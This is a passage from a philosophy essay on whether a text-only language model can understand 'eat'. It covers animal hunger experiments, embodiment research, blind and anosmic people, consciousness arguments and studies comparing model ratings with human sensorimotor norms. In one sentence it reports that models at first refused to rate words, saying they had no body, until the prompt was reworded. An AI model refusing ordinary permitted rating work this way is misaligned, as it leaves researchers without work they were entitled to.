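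Matthen disagrees. He thinks hunger is a desire to eat that doesn't derive from any other desire. He defines a desire as a state that represents an outcome in a way that is enough on its own to motivate the animal to bring it about. He gives the example of his dog, which, when hungry, eats what is in its bowl unless something distracts it or it is waiting for permission. It doesn't need to know that the food will restore its energy or make it less hungry. Matthen adds that hunger is useful because it leaves the animal a choice. A sponge can feed on whatever drifts past, but a dog can't look for food, sleep and run from a threat at the same time, so its hunger has to compete with other desires.

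Matthen and Butlin mostly describe different stages of a meal. Matthen's dog is standing over its bowl, like a rat at the flap, and at that point hunger does seem to act directly. Butlin's evidence comes from a few steps earlier, at the lever, where the animal's behavior depends on the value it has learned. Hunger could therefore be a desire to eat food that is already in front of the animal without being a desire to do whatever will bring food.

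Both stages connect the animal with eating. If Matthen is right, hunger is about the activity of eating, which no one could say of the frog's response to a moving speck. (His definition assumes that hunger represents something, and a theory of biological function would have to explain why.) The rat's valuing of pellets is connected with eating because the rat learned what they were worth by eating them. This is good evidence for premise 1, but it shows a gap in what the rat knows. If it could think "pellets are for eating, and I am full", it would leave the lever alone the first time it was full.

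### The salt experiment

One experiment seems to contradict all this. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. From time to time a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats hated it. When a different lever slid out of the opposite wall, the rat got sugar water, and when a third lever appeared, it got nothing. After at least 50 rounds of training, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

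Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats two drugs that make the body react as if it were severely short of salt. The next day the salt lever appeared again, with no salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, sniffed it and gnawed it, though they had only ever found that salt water disgusting. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its appeal.

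Most theories of learning say that a signal is worth what it has led to in the past, so the salt lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted salt in their new state. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula, which in simplified form is

V = (r + log κ) + γV′

Here V is how attractive the lever is now, r is the value it has acquired from past experience, κ stands for the animal's present bodily state, and γV′ is the discounted value of what comes later. Suppose that r is −2 and that nothing comes later. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so V is −2 and the rat keeps away. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5 and V is about +3. (The numbers are made up, but the change of sign is what the experiment found.)

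A shortage of salt made only the salt lever attractive, so κ can't be a general boost to everything. Something in the rat had to match what its body lacked with what the lever stood for, and the formula leaves this out. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever brought back a memory of saltiness, and that the brain immediately gave this memory a new value. If the rats had remembered only that the lever was bad, the shortage of salt would have had nothing to act on. So this experiment tells us more than the others about what the rats represented, which was a particular taste. The link between lacking salt and valuing that taste must be largely innate, since none of these rats had had the chance to learn it.

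The result contradicts incentive learning less than it seems to. Salt had come whatever the rat did, so gnawing at the lever was not a way of getting it and fails the first of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions. The lever had become the target of a craving, much as the sight of a bottle can be for an alcoholic. Robinson and Berridge note that, in other studies, rats newly short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it again. They also mention Kenyan elephants that reportedly follow the smell of smoke back to a volcano where they once chewed salty rocks. The elephants do get salt this way, but their journey alone doesn't show whether they are going there for salt or are just drawn to the smoke.

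### What the dog thinks is in the bowl

These experiments support attributing something like beliefs and desires to a rat. Two philosophers recognized that we naturally do this for dogs, but thought such attributions were unjustified, or at least that we couldn't say what the beliefs were.

In his essay "Rational Animals" (1982), Donald Davidson discusses a story by Norman Malcolm about a dog that chases a cat. The cat runs toward an oak but climbs a maple instead, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree, and sees no good way to answer. To think of something as a tree, he says, a creature needs many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. No particular belief is essential, but without plenty of them there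 is no reason to say the thought is about a tree.

The same question arises for "eat". We say that the dog wants to eat its dinner, but does it want to eat, to have that taste in its mouth, or to empty the bowl? In a person, these are different desires. Someone who wants to eat will accept a sandwich instead, and someone who wants an empty bowl can tip the food into the bin.

Stephen Stich had reached a milder conclusion in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). His dog, Fido, seems to believe that a meaty bone is buried in the yard. But Fido doesn't know what bones do in a body or where meat comes from. Stich thinks we are comfortable saying what somebody believes only when their related beliefs are much like ours, and Fido's are not. Fido may well have states that work like beliefs, but no English sentence gives their content exactly.

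Stich's point doesn't count against premise 1. If he is right, the reason may be that English has no word for the way a dog sorts the edible from the rest. Experiments can narrow the possibilities without supplying a perfect translation. In 1928, Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys that ate lettuce at other times refused it and kept searching. "That sweet stuff I saw" is a close enough description of what the monkey was looking for, whereas "something to eat" is too broad and "a yellow fruit rich in potassium" surely credits the monkey with too much knowledge.

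Davidson denied that the dog has any beliefs. Besides the point about trees, he argued that a believer must grasp that a belief can be wrong, which requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. Tinklepaugh's monkey looks like a counterexample, since it seemed to notice that the world wasn't as it had expected. Davidson could answer that the lettuce startled the monkey without making it think it had been mistaken. But that standard is so high that many two-year-olds would fail it, even though a two-year-old who says "more banana" seems to believe that there is some. Davidson's demand for a whole network of beliefs is more plausible if a believer can meet it to different degrees, since people could think about eating for thousands of years before anyone knew what a stomach does.

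The philosopher Colin Allen suggests that we have reason to credit an animal with a concept if it can sort things into kinds, detect some of its own sorting mistakes and get better at sorting as a result. An animal without language could meet this standard. A dog that carries off a rubber sausage, drops it after one bite and sniffs the next one first seems to meet it for the concept of *food*. But the dog can do all this without thinking about eating, which is something that animals do.

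### Thinking that the cat eats

Gareth Evans, whose theory of names Grindrod adapted for language models, proposed a test that bears directly on this difference, which he called the generality constraint. It requires that someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Whoever can think "I eat" and "the cat sleeps" can therefore think "the cat eats" and "I sleep". Evans's reason was that having a concept is having a single ability that a thinker uses in many thoughts. If someone could think of eating only in the thought "I eat", we would have no grounds for saying that the thought had a separate part for eating.

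The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment combined what they had learned about the results of their own pressing with what they had separately learned about their own meals. A rat could do this without thinking of eating as something another rat might do.

The psychologist Bennett Galef and his colleagues found that a rat that smells a new food on another rat's breath will later prefer that food. Rats came to prefer the food even when the companion they sniffed was ill after eating, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on the thought "she ate that, and she's fine". The smell of food together with carbon disulfide, a chemical in rats' breath, is enough to produce it. A rat that could think "she ate that" and "that made me ill" should, by Evans's standard, also be able to think "that made her ill". It may have that thought and not use it, but these experiments give us no reason to suppose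 so.

Male Eurasian jays, which feed their mates in the spring, may connect another bird's eating with what she wants now. In 2013, Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues let males watch through a window while a female ate her fill of one kind of insect larva, then gave them a choice of two kinds to offer her. The males tended to choose the kind she hadn't just eaten, but only when they had been able to see her meal. Their own appetites can't explain this, because they hadn't eaten the larvae themselves. However, the experiment involved only a few birds, and a rule such as "bring her something different from what you saw her with" would give the same results.

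Some defenders of animal concepts say that Evans requires too much. Peter Carruthers argues that a creature need only be able to combine a concept with *some* of its other concepts, since people also have thoughts they can't combine. Elisabeth Camp treats generality as a matter of degree. On her view, an animal that works out how to reach an absent goal by combining information it acquired at different times is already thinking with concepts of a limited kind. The rat in the devaluation experiment arguably has a concept by either standard, but the concept would be something like "getting those pellets". The combinations the rat can't make are the ones that matter most for a concept of *eating*, because the word "eat" applies to whales, spiders and strangers as readily as to oneself.

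A language model has the opposite profile. It handles "the cat eats", "the cat would have eaten if the door had been open" and "nobody at the funeral ate", along with sentences that no one has written before, such as one about a tortoise that eats only on popes' birthdays. But Evans's test is about thoughts rather than sentences, so the model passes only if it has an inner state that is about eating and uses that same state in handling all of these sentences. Good answers make it more likely that the model reuses one state, since doing so saves capacity, but they don't establish that the state is about eating.

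### What the animal's wanting contributes

The model has more range than the rat, but the rat wants food in a way the model does not. A concept of eating may need both, depending on what wanting contributes that range alone does not.

The best candidate is a standard of success that belongs to the animal. When Tinklepaugh's monkey found lettuce, nobody had to tell it that this wasn't what it was looking for. Its search went on until it found the banana or gave up. Likewise, a hungry rat stops when it has eaten, and no picture of a pellet or sound that goes with pellets will satisfy it for long. This helps to explain why the animal's state is about something in the world and not just about another signal. The mushroom model had no such standard of its own, since its raters decided what counted as success. (Whether any machine wants things in this sense depends on how people build it and what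 its goals do for it.)

Wanting food helps a creature refer to things, mainly to food, but it isn't enough for having a concept of eating. A creature can want pellets, and know how to get them, without being able to think that it ate yesterday, that its neighbor is eating now or that a guest should eat first. Nor can it decide to fast, because it would have to think of eating as something not to do. A speaker who couldn't use "eat" in any of these ordinary ways wouldn't understand the word.

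This makes premise 2 harder to state. If understanding "eat" requires a concept connected with eating in the way a hungry rat's states are, that connection is at most one part of the concept, and a defender of the premise has to show that the other parts don't make up a concept of eating without it. Child development gives the premise some support, since babies want milk long before they can think about other people eating. But what comes first in a child need not be part of every concept of eating, just as people who have never had fingers can understand numbers even though children learn to count on theirs.

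## Whether understanding "eat" needs the experience of eating

Perhaps a text-only model lacks a concept of eating because it has never tasted food or felt it go down, as an animal usually does when it gets the food it wants. John Locke considered a similar question in the 17th century, in *An essay concerning human understanding*. He thought words could not give the taste of pineapple to someone who had never eaten one, and he invited anyone who disagreed to find words that could. Comparing pineapple to other fruits, he thought, would only bring those fruits to mind.

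Locke believed that words can't convey a taste because it has no parts for a definition to list. A definition works when something does have parts and the listener has already experienced them. Someone who knows all the colors but has never seen a rainbow can learn what "rainbow" means from the shape, size and order of its bands, but a person born blind can't. Locke mentions a blind man who, after long study, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

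By this standard, "eat" is more like "rainbow" than "scarlet". Its definition mentions food, a mouth and swallowing, and Locke thought we get the idea of movement through touch as well as sight. So a person who had never eaten could work out much of its meaning from other experiences. A text-only model couldn't, on his view, because it has had none of the experiences that the words in the definition stand for.

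David Hume, in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, used the same fruit to argue that simple ideas are copies of earlier, livelier experiences. He counted hunger among these experiences, so it seems to follow that someone who had never been hungry would have no idea of hunger. But Hume described an exception. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade if he saw the others laid out in order. Hume thought this case too unusual to matter, but it may be quite common with food, since someone who has eaten oranges and lemons can probably imagine the taste of a grapefruit fairly closely.

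### Knowing what eating is like

David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, wrote about Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. He was replying to the philosopher Frank Jackson, who had imagined a scientist called Mary. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about color vision. When she leaves the room and sees colors, she seems to learn what it is like to see them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson took this as proof that not all facts are physical, though he gave up the argument in the late 1990s.

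In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) agreed that no lesson could teach anyone what Vegemite tastes like, but he denied that people who haven't tasted it are missing a fact. He said that tasting it gives them abilities instead. They can then remember, recognize and imagine the taste, and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

Lewis illustrated the point with a machine that combines two devices. One stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses it to recognize that pattern again. If someone gives the machine a full description of a new pattern, it still has no template for it. Lewis says the machine then lacks an ability but has the information, though in a form it can't use.

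The question-answering device resembles a chatbot. If Lewis is right, a chatbot that has never tasted soup needn't be missing any fact about eating soup. However, he assumes that what the device stores is about something, which is disputed for language models.

On Lewis's view, knowing what eating is differs from knowing what it is like. Most uses of "eat" require only knowing what it is. A nurse who asks whether a patient has eaten wants to know whether there is food in his stomach, and neither of them has to imagine a taste. Someone who has never tasted anything would have more trouble with "bland", or with judging whether pudding would be nice after a curry.

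It is less clear that knowing what an experience is like is *only* an ability. Some people can't imagine tastes at all, but presumably know what coffee tastes like while drinking it. Lewis could answer that they can still recognize the taste. But they seem to know what it is like from the first sip, whether or not they will recognize it tomorrow.

Lewis never tasted Vegemite. Most philosophers would say that he therefore didn't know what it was like, but Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that such knowledge can be more or less exact. Someone who has had soy sauce and strong beef stock may know roughly what Vegemite is like. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, similarly disputes L. A. Paul's claim that people can't know what some experiences are like without having them, however much they read or hear. Kind thinks that a skilled person can imagine an unfamiliar experience by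 building on familiar ones. Both views suggest how people could know something about the taste of a food they haven't eaten, but they don't obviously apply to a text-only model, which has no familiar experiences to build on.

### The theory that concepts reuse perception and action

Psychology has a modern version of Locke's and Hume's view. In 1999, Lawrence Barsalou proposed that concepts reuse the brain systems people perceive and act with. As a child eats, she attends to parts of the experience, such as the smell of toast, the movement of her jaw or the way her hunger fades. Her memory stores traces of these parts and groups the traces from many meals into what Barsalou calls a simulator. When she later hears the word "eat", the simulator partly re-creates the seeing, tasting and moving, in a way that depends on the sentence. "He ate the soup" might bring back warmth and a spoon, whereas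 "the lion ate the zebra" would bring back neither. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, stress that people construct these simulations and don't just replay past experiences, so they can think about a dragon without having seen one.

If a concept of eating has to consist of such traces, a text-only model can't have one, because it has no record of its own perceptions and movements to reuse.

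The best-known evidence for theories of this kind comes from a brain-imaging study that Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller published in 2004. Fourteen people silently read verbs for actions of the face, arm or leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". In a separate task, they moved their tongue, fingers or feet to show which brain areas control these movements. The three kinds of verb activated different places along the brain's motor areas, which overlapped with or lay next to the places that were active when people moved the matching body part. In 2006, Julio González and colleagues reported a similar result for smell, with words such as "cinnamon" activating areas that process odors.

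Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 2008 that this motor activity might follow understanding and not be part of it. A reader may first understand "kick" through an amodal concept, which isn't tied to any sense or movement, and activity may then spread to the motor areas linked with that concept. Similarly, the word "lemon" can make a reader's mouth water, but nobody thinks the reader understands the word by salivating. The type of scan that Hauk and colleagues used can't easily show which comes first, because it measures changes in blood flow that take several seconds to build up.

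As Ostarek and Bottini explain, Mahon and Caramazza think that a concept without links to perception and action would still be a concept, but an "isolated" or "impoverished" one. If a text-only model has a concept of eating at all, it may be of this kind.

Ostarek and Bottini find the same weakness in much of the other evidence. In one common experiment, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, and then say whether a picture shows something the sentence mentioned. They answer faster if the eagle in the picture has its wings open than if they are closed. They may have pictured a flying eagle as they read, but they could also have worked out, without picturing anything, that a bird in the sky has its wings open.

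The better test, according to Ostarek and Bottini, is to find out what happens to understanding when people can't simulate. They distinguish three possibilities:

- Simulation is strictly necessary, so people who can't simulate can't understand.
- Simulation isn't necessary, but it helps people who can do it.
- Simulation neither is necessary nor helps.

Pulvermüller, Hauk and colleagues provided some evidence against the last of these in 2005, when they stimulated people's motor areas with magnetic pulses. Stimulating the arm area made people quicker to recognize arm words than leg words, and stimulating the leg area had the opposite effect. But the participants only had to say whether a string of letters was a real word, which is a much simpler task than understanding a story about a hamburger.

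Other researchers have had mixed results. In 2008, Postle and colleagues looked for the same map of body parts in the motor areas as people read action words, but didn't find it. Ostarek and Bottini also cite an analysis of many brain-imaging studies of action concepts, which found consistent activity in and around areas that respond to visible movement, but not in motor areas. So even people who can kick may understand the word more through what kicking looks like than through how to do it.

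The evidence from patients is also mixed. Boulenger and colleagues reported in 2008 that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, processed action verbs less well than nouns when they were off their medication, and that the difference largely disappeared when they took it. But in 2010, Papeo and colleagues described some people with brain damage who could no longer carry out actions properly but still understood the words for them, and others who could carry out the actions but had trouble understanding the words. These cases would be hard to explain if understanding "pick" were simply a matter of getting the hand ready to pick something up.

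### People who lack part of the experience

Ostarek and Bottini report that people born without hands understand and remember hand actions much as other people do, and that their eyes move ahead of the hand as usual when they watch someone reach for an object. In one study, though, they did worse at holding actions in short-term memory. So being able to simulate hand movements seems to help with some tasks, but people can understand hand actions without it. They may be relying on sight, however, since they have watched other people use their hands all their lives.

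Color is a better test, because nobody can hear or touch it. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has studied what people born blind know about appearances. In one experiment, which the magazine Inverse described, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and color. The two groups mostly agreed, but not about color. According to Ostarek and Bottini, the blind participants didn't seem to know what colors animals usually are. Other people's talk is a poor guide to animals' colors. English speakers often mention black sheep, for instance, although most sheep are white.

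The blind and sighted participants also disagreed in smaller ways. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The blind participants seem to have worked out much of what they got right from the kind of animal. For example, someone who knows that bats are mammals can infer that they have fur.

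Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) also asked about objects in a later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same color than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. A banana's color comes from the kind of thing it is and a stop sign's color serves a purpose, while people can have a car in any color they like.

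The blind participants were weaker on isolated facts about color but understood how color works much as everyone else did. This is nearly the reverse of a common intuition, which Bedny traces to Locke in an article by the US National Eye Institute (2021), that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of color. According to a *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who have been blind from an early age even share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

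Some differences may involve more than missing facts. *Haptic Compensation* also cites a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color to sort them into groups. Knowing that tomatoes are red seems to have played little part in how they thought about tomatoes.

Smell is closer to eating, since much of what people call the taste of food is its smell. In a 2022 study, Laura Speed and colleagues compared people who had lost their sense of smell with people who still had it. They found no difference in how well the two groups recognized words for smells and tastes or judged which of those words had similar meanings. But people who have lost their sense of smell may still remember what cinnamon was like.

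People who have never been able to smell don't have such memories. Akshita Joshi and colleagues scanned 14 of them in 2020 as they read words such as "banana", and found that some brain areas that combine information from several senses were more active than in other people. This may mean that they were using other kinds of experience to make up for the missing one. But a person who has never smelled a banana could show unusual brain activity whether they understood the word perfectly or only in part.

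Hunger is harder to study, because people who eat enough to stay alive have usually felt it. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery in 1953, later rated his hunger about the same before and after a meal. He still spoke and understood everyday English, but he was 27 when he had the operation, so he'd already had plenty of time to learn what hunger was.

The nearest comparison may be with people born unable to feel pain, which, like hunger, tells us about the state of our bodies. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 of them with other people. After reading about painful situations, both groups gave similar ratings of how much each situation would hurt. They were also about equally good at recognizing pain in people's faces. But when they watched videos of injuries with no visible faces or sounds of distress, those who couldn't feel pain gave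 lower and more variable ratings. Someone who had never been hungry might likewise understand what people say about hunger but still misjudge how long a guest could wait for dinner.

Some babies are born with a gap in the tube between the mouth and the stomach, and can't eat by mouth until surgeons repair it. The psychiatrist George Engel and his colleagues followed one of them, a girl they called Monica, for about 30 years. For roughly her first two years, adults fed her through an opening in her stomach while she lay flat. As a child she fed her dolls in a similar position, and she later bottle-fed her own babies without cradling them. So Monica's early experience affected how she fed others, although she plainly knew what feeding a baby was for. Engel and his colleagues studied her behavior, not her vocabulary, so the case is only indirect evidence about "eat".

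### How far the comparison with a language model goes

These people seem to refute the strongest version of premise 2, which says that nobody can understand a word for an action or sensation without having experienced it. But even if people can do without hands, sight, smell or pain individually, it doesn't follow that a language model can do without all of them.

Ostarek and Bottini explain how one kind of experience can stand in for another. Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted people gave very similar answers when asked how close in meaning verbs such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" are. The answers depended mostly on how intense and steady the light is. Blind people know intensity and steadiness from sound and touch, so they could be simulating these verbs with the senses they have. Someone who had always been fed through a tube could do the same with "eat". They would have swallowed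 saliva, put a finger in their mouth and sat with other people who were eating, and they would probably have felt their stomach fill.

A text-only model can't make these substitutions because, like Harnad's learner who has only a dictionary, it has no grounded words to start from. The evidence is therefore consistent with a weaker version of premise 2, that a person who understands "eat" must have had *some* experience of a body and its surroundings.

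The color studies give some reason to doubt even this version. Substitution works well for "glimmer", but no sound or texture could tell a blind person that stop signs are all the same color. Blind people must have learned much of what they know about color from other people's words, and the participants understood it well enough to draw new conclusions. An opponent of premise 2 can point out that most of this understanding came from language. A defender can answer that the participants already knew what a surface was and had stopped at a road. The studies don't settle the dispute, because no participant lacked all experience.

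### Whether understanding has to be conscious

Understanding may also be tied to experience because it is itself something people feel. Harnad thinks understanding has two sides: what a system can do, and what it feels like to understand. He grants that ChatGPT can do an astonishing amount, but says it also *feels like something* to understand that the cat is on the mat. In *Doing and Feeling*, he adds that a burglar alarm or a chatbot can detect and report its own internal states without feeling anything. He is more cautious about whether cognition requires feeling. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he says only that sentience *may* be a necessary part of cognition, and admits that he can't explain why it should be.

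Understanding language does seem to come with a feeling. The philosopher Galen Strawson compares a Frenchman with an Englishman who knows no French as they listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds but have different experiences, presumably because only the Frenchman understands what is said.

It is harder to show that the feeling is part of understanding rather than something that accompanies it. Mahon and Caramazza raised the same question about motor activity. The feeling can occur without the understanding. A man who thinks that "fast" means "eat quickly" may feel that he has understood the instruction to fast before surgery, and eat a quick breakfast that morning. Understanding may also occur without much feeling, as when someone deep in conversation hears "Don't eat that" and puts the sandwich down.

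The brain can process at least some aspects of a word's meaning unconsciously. In 1983, the psychologist Anthony Marcel reported that a word flashed too briefly for people to notice could still help them recognize a word with a related meaning. Critics doubted that the words had really gone unnoticed, but later experiments with stricter checks found similar effects. These effects are fleeting, though, and occur in people who are otherwise awake and aware. Searle's answer to such cases is that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. On this view, a sleeping cook still knows what eating is because she could think about it consciously when she wakes up.

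Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, argue that people who disagree about language models often just mean different things by "understand". They ask readers to imagine a chatbot called Z that does as well as people on every language test anyone could devise, seemingly without any experience. (In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experiences.) Readers who say Z understands mean what Goldstein and Stanovsky call *functional understanding*, which is performing a task at least as well as a human expert. Readers who say Z doesn't understand require *conscious understanding*, which is that same level of performance together with experience.

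One might object that how Z produces its answers matters, since it could be looking them all up in a huge table. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that there are infinitely many meaningful sentences and Z can store only finitely many answers. If Z relied on a table, it would fail on some of those sentences, but by definition Z doesn't fail where people succeed.

By Goldstein and Stanovsky's definition of conscious understanding, the man in Searle's Chinese room consciously understands Chinese, because he is conscious and his answers in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's. Searle denies that the man understands Chinese. The definition requires experience but doesn't require any link between the experience and the task. Searle thinks the man has no idea that 吃 is about eating. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote a later passage in which Searle says that a program isn't enough for "consciousness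 or intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. They take this as confirmation that consciousness was his real concern, but he mentions intentionality as well.

A defender of premise 2 could also say that Z fails to understand "eat" because it has never dealt with food, whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky assume that experience is the only difference between Z and a person, but Z runs on computer hardware and has no body.

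Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), argue that Z's kind of understanding is real understanding. They distinguish structural meaning, which is how concepts fit together and constrain one another, from phenomenal access to meaning, which is experiencing it. In their main example, Évariste Galois's definition of a mathematical group implied many facts about groups that no one had yet thought of. They conclude that meaning can exist without anyone being conscious of it, and that a system can respond to it without feeling anything, much as a robot can dance.

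They accept that seeing red enriches a person's grasp of redness, but say that it adds no new meaning. Mary already understood color, they argue, and leaving her room gives her a new way to access what she knew. Lewis's view is similar, except that he describes what she gains as an ability. Yet they say in a footnote that people's senses sort colors into categories, so that Mary's first sight of color gives her "a certain meaningful content". This seems hard to reconcile with the claim that she gains no new meaning.

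The example of groups works better for mathematics than for food. A group is defined by its structure, so anything with that structure is a group. But structure alone didn't settle whether the four circular definitions were about eating or breathing. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi answer that people act as the model's senses, by putting what they have seen and tasted into the text it learns from. That answer depends on the earlier arguments that a model can get its reference from other people. If those arguments fail, removing the requirement of consciousness won't be enough to show that the model understands "eat".

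| View | What "understand" means | Could a chatbot that feels nothing understand "eat"? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Stanovsky, functional understanding | Performing as well as a human expert | Yes |
| Goldstein and Stanovsky, conscious understanding | Performing that well and having experiences | No |
| Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi | Responding to the way meanings fit together | Yes |
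| Searle | Having states that are about eating and could become conscious | No |
| Harnad | Connecting the word with eating through one's own senses and actions, and feeling that one understands | No |

Harnad describes the feeling of understanding a sentence, which is different from the feeling of eating. A woman who has never eaten by mouth could have the feeling of understanding when she reads that Ana ate the soup. If a chatbot can't have it, then the chatbot doesn't understand "seven" or "Tuesday" any better than it understands "eat". So someone who argues that language models don't understand because they aren't conscious doesn't need premise 2 or the hungry dog. They need a reason to think that the machine feels nothing. Its lack of a stomach isn't enough, since that would at most rule out feelings that depend on having one.

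## What language models have learned about eating from text

Researchers often measure how much a language model has learned about eating by comparing its answers with sensorimotor norms. These are people's average ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and each part of the body.

The Lancaster norms, which Dermot Lynott and his colleagues published in 2020, cover about 40,000 English words. People rated from 0 to 5 how much they experience each word through taste, smell, touch, hearing, sight and sensations inside the body. They also rated how much they experience it through actions of the mouth and throat, the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the torso, and the rest of the head. "Lemon" has an average taste rating of 4.45. We expect "eat" to score high for taste, the mouth and sensations inside the body, and "Tuesday" to score close to 0 for all three.

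### Four models from 2023

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 of these words. At first the models kept replying that they had no body and so couldn't experience anything. The researchers then asked how much *human beings* experience each word, which a model can answer from what people have written. They also collected ratings for features with no direct link to a sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is.

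To measure agreement, Xu and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the words. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. For each sense and body part, they calculated this correlation for many pairs of people, and then for each model paired with many people. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average person–person correlation − average model–person correlation) / s

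Here s is the typical spread of the correlations within each group. If pairs of people have an average correlation of 0.70, a model and a person average 0.42, and s is 0.10, then d is (0.70 − 0.42) / 0.10 = 2.8. If both groups of correlations follow bell curves, the curves overlap by about 16 percent at this value and by about 1 percent when d is 5. When d is 0, the model agrees with people as well, on average, as people agree with one another.

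Three of the things people rated are especially close to eating:

| Model | Trained on images? | d for taste | d for sensations inside the body | d for mouth and throat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 2.79 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| PaLM | No | 5.46 | 3.46 | 1.68 |
| Gemini | Yes | 5.03 | 4.06 | 2.53 |

Across everything they tested, Xu and colleagues found that models agreed with people most on features with no direct link to the body, such as pleasantness, less on the senses, and least on movement. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the first group of features, there was no sign that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. That was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model that learns only from text gets an impoverished picture of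 what people sense and do.

GPT-4's result for taste doesn't fit this conclusion well. It agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with one another, although it had never tasted anything. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 largely because its training included images, since it improved most on the features that correlate with sight in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. But taste hardly correlates with sight (0.01), so images should have helped least there. Gemini's training also included images, and its gap for taste was very large.

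Pictures may still have helped a little. A photograph of a lemon on a plate suggests that people eat lemons, even though taste and sight are unrelated across thousands of words because most visible things aren't food. GPT-4 may also have been a better model for other reasons, such as more training text or more practice at following instructions. Its developer, OpenAI, hasn't published enough about the training for outsiders to tell.

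The conclusion is more convincing for movement. Xu and colleagues also compared how the models and people group words when several ratings are considered together. "Pasta" and "roses" might both score high for smell, for example, but people's other ratings put "pasta" closer to "noodles". On this measure, the two OpenAI models resembled people only slightly less for the senses than for features such as pleasantness, but much less for movement. One possible reason is that people rarely write about movement. A restaurant reviewer may describe the taste of a steak at length without mentioning how their tongue pushed the meat between their back teeth.

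### Why taste is hard to score

*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of eight models in which GPT-4o rated "lemon" 4.49 for taste, almost exactly the human average, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01. Gemma's rating is plainly wrong, but it might reflect trouble with the rating scale more than ignorance of lemons.

Other low scores for taste are harder to interpret because most words have nothing to do with food. The made-up ratings in this table show the problem.

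| Word | People's rating for taste | A model's rating for taste |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| honey | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| carpet | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| cloud | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| theory | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tuesday | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The model gives the foods exactly the right ratings and rates the other four words as having almost no taste, but its rank correlation with people is only 0.43 because it puts those four words in the opposite order. The Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the ratings, is above 0.99. Conde and colleagues found a similar difference in their real data, where the models did considerably better on taste and smell by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. They recommend reporting both. Xu and colleagues used rank correlations, so some of the disagreement they found about taste may concern words like "carpet".

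The same problem affects a study that tried to improve a model's ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words, then tested it on a separate set. Its rank correlation with people rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven senses and body parts. For taste, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, the lowest final figure. Wu and colleagues think the taste ratings gave the model little to learn from, since most were below 1. That is plausible, but the low ratings would also have made any improvement harder to detect.

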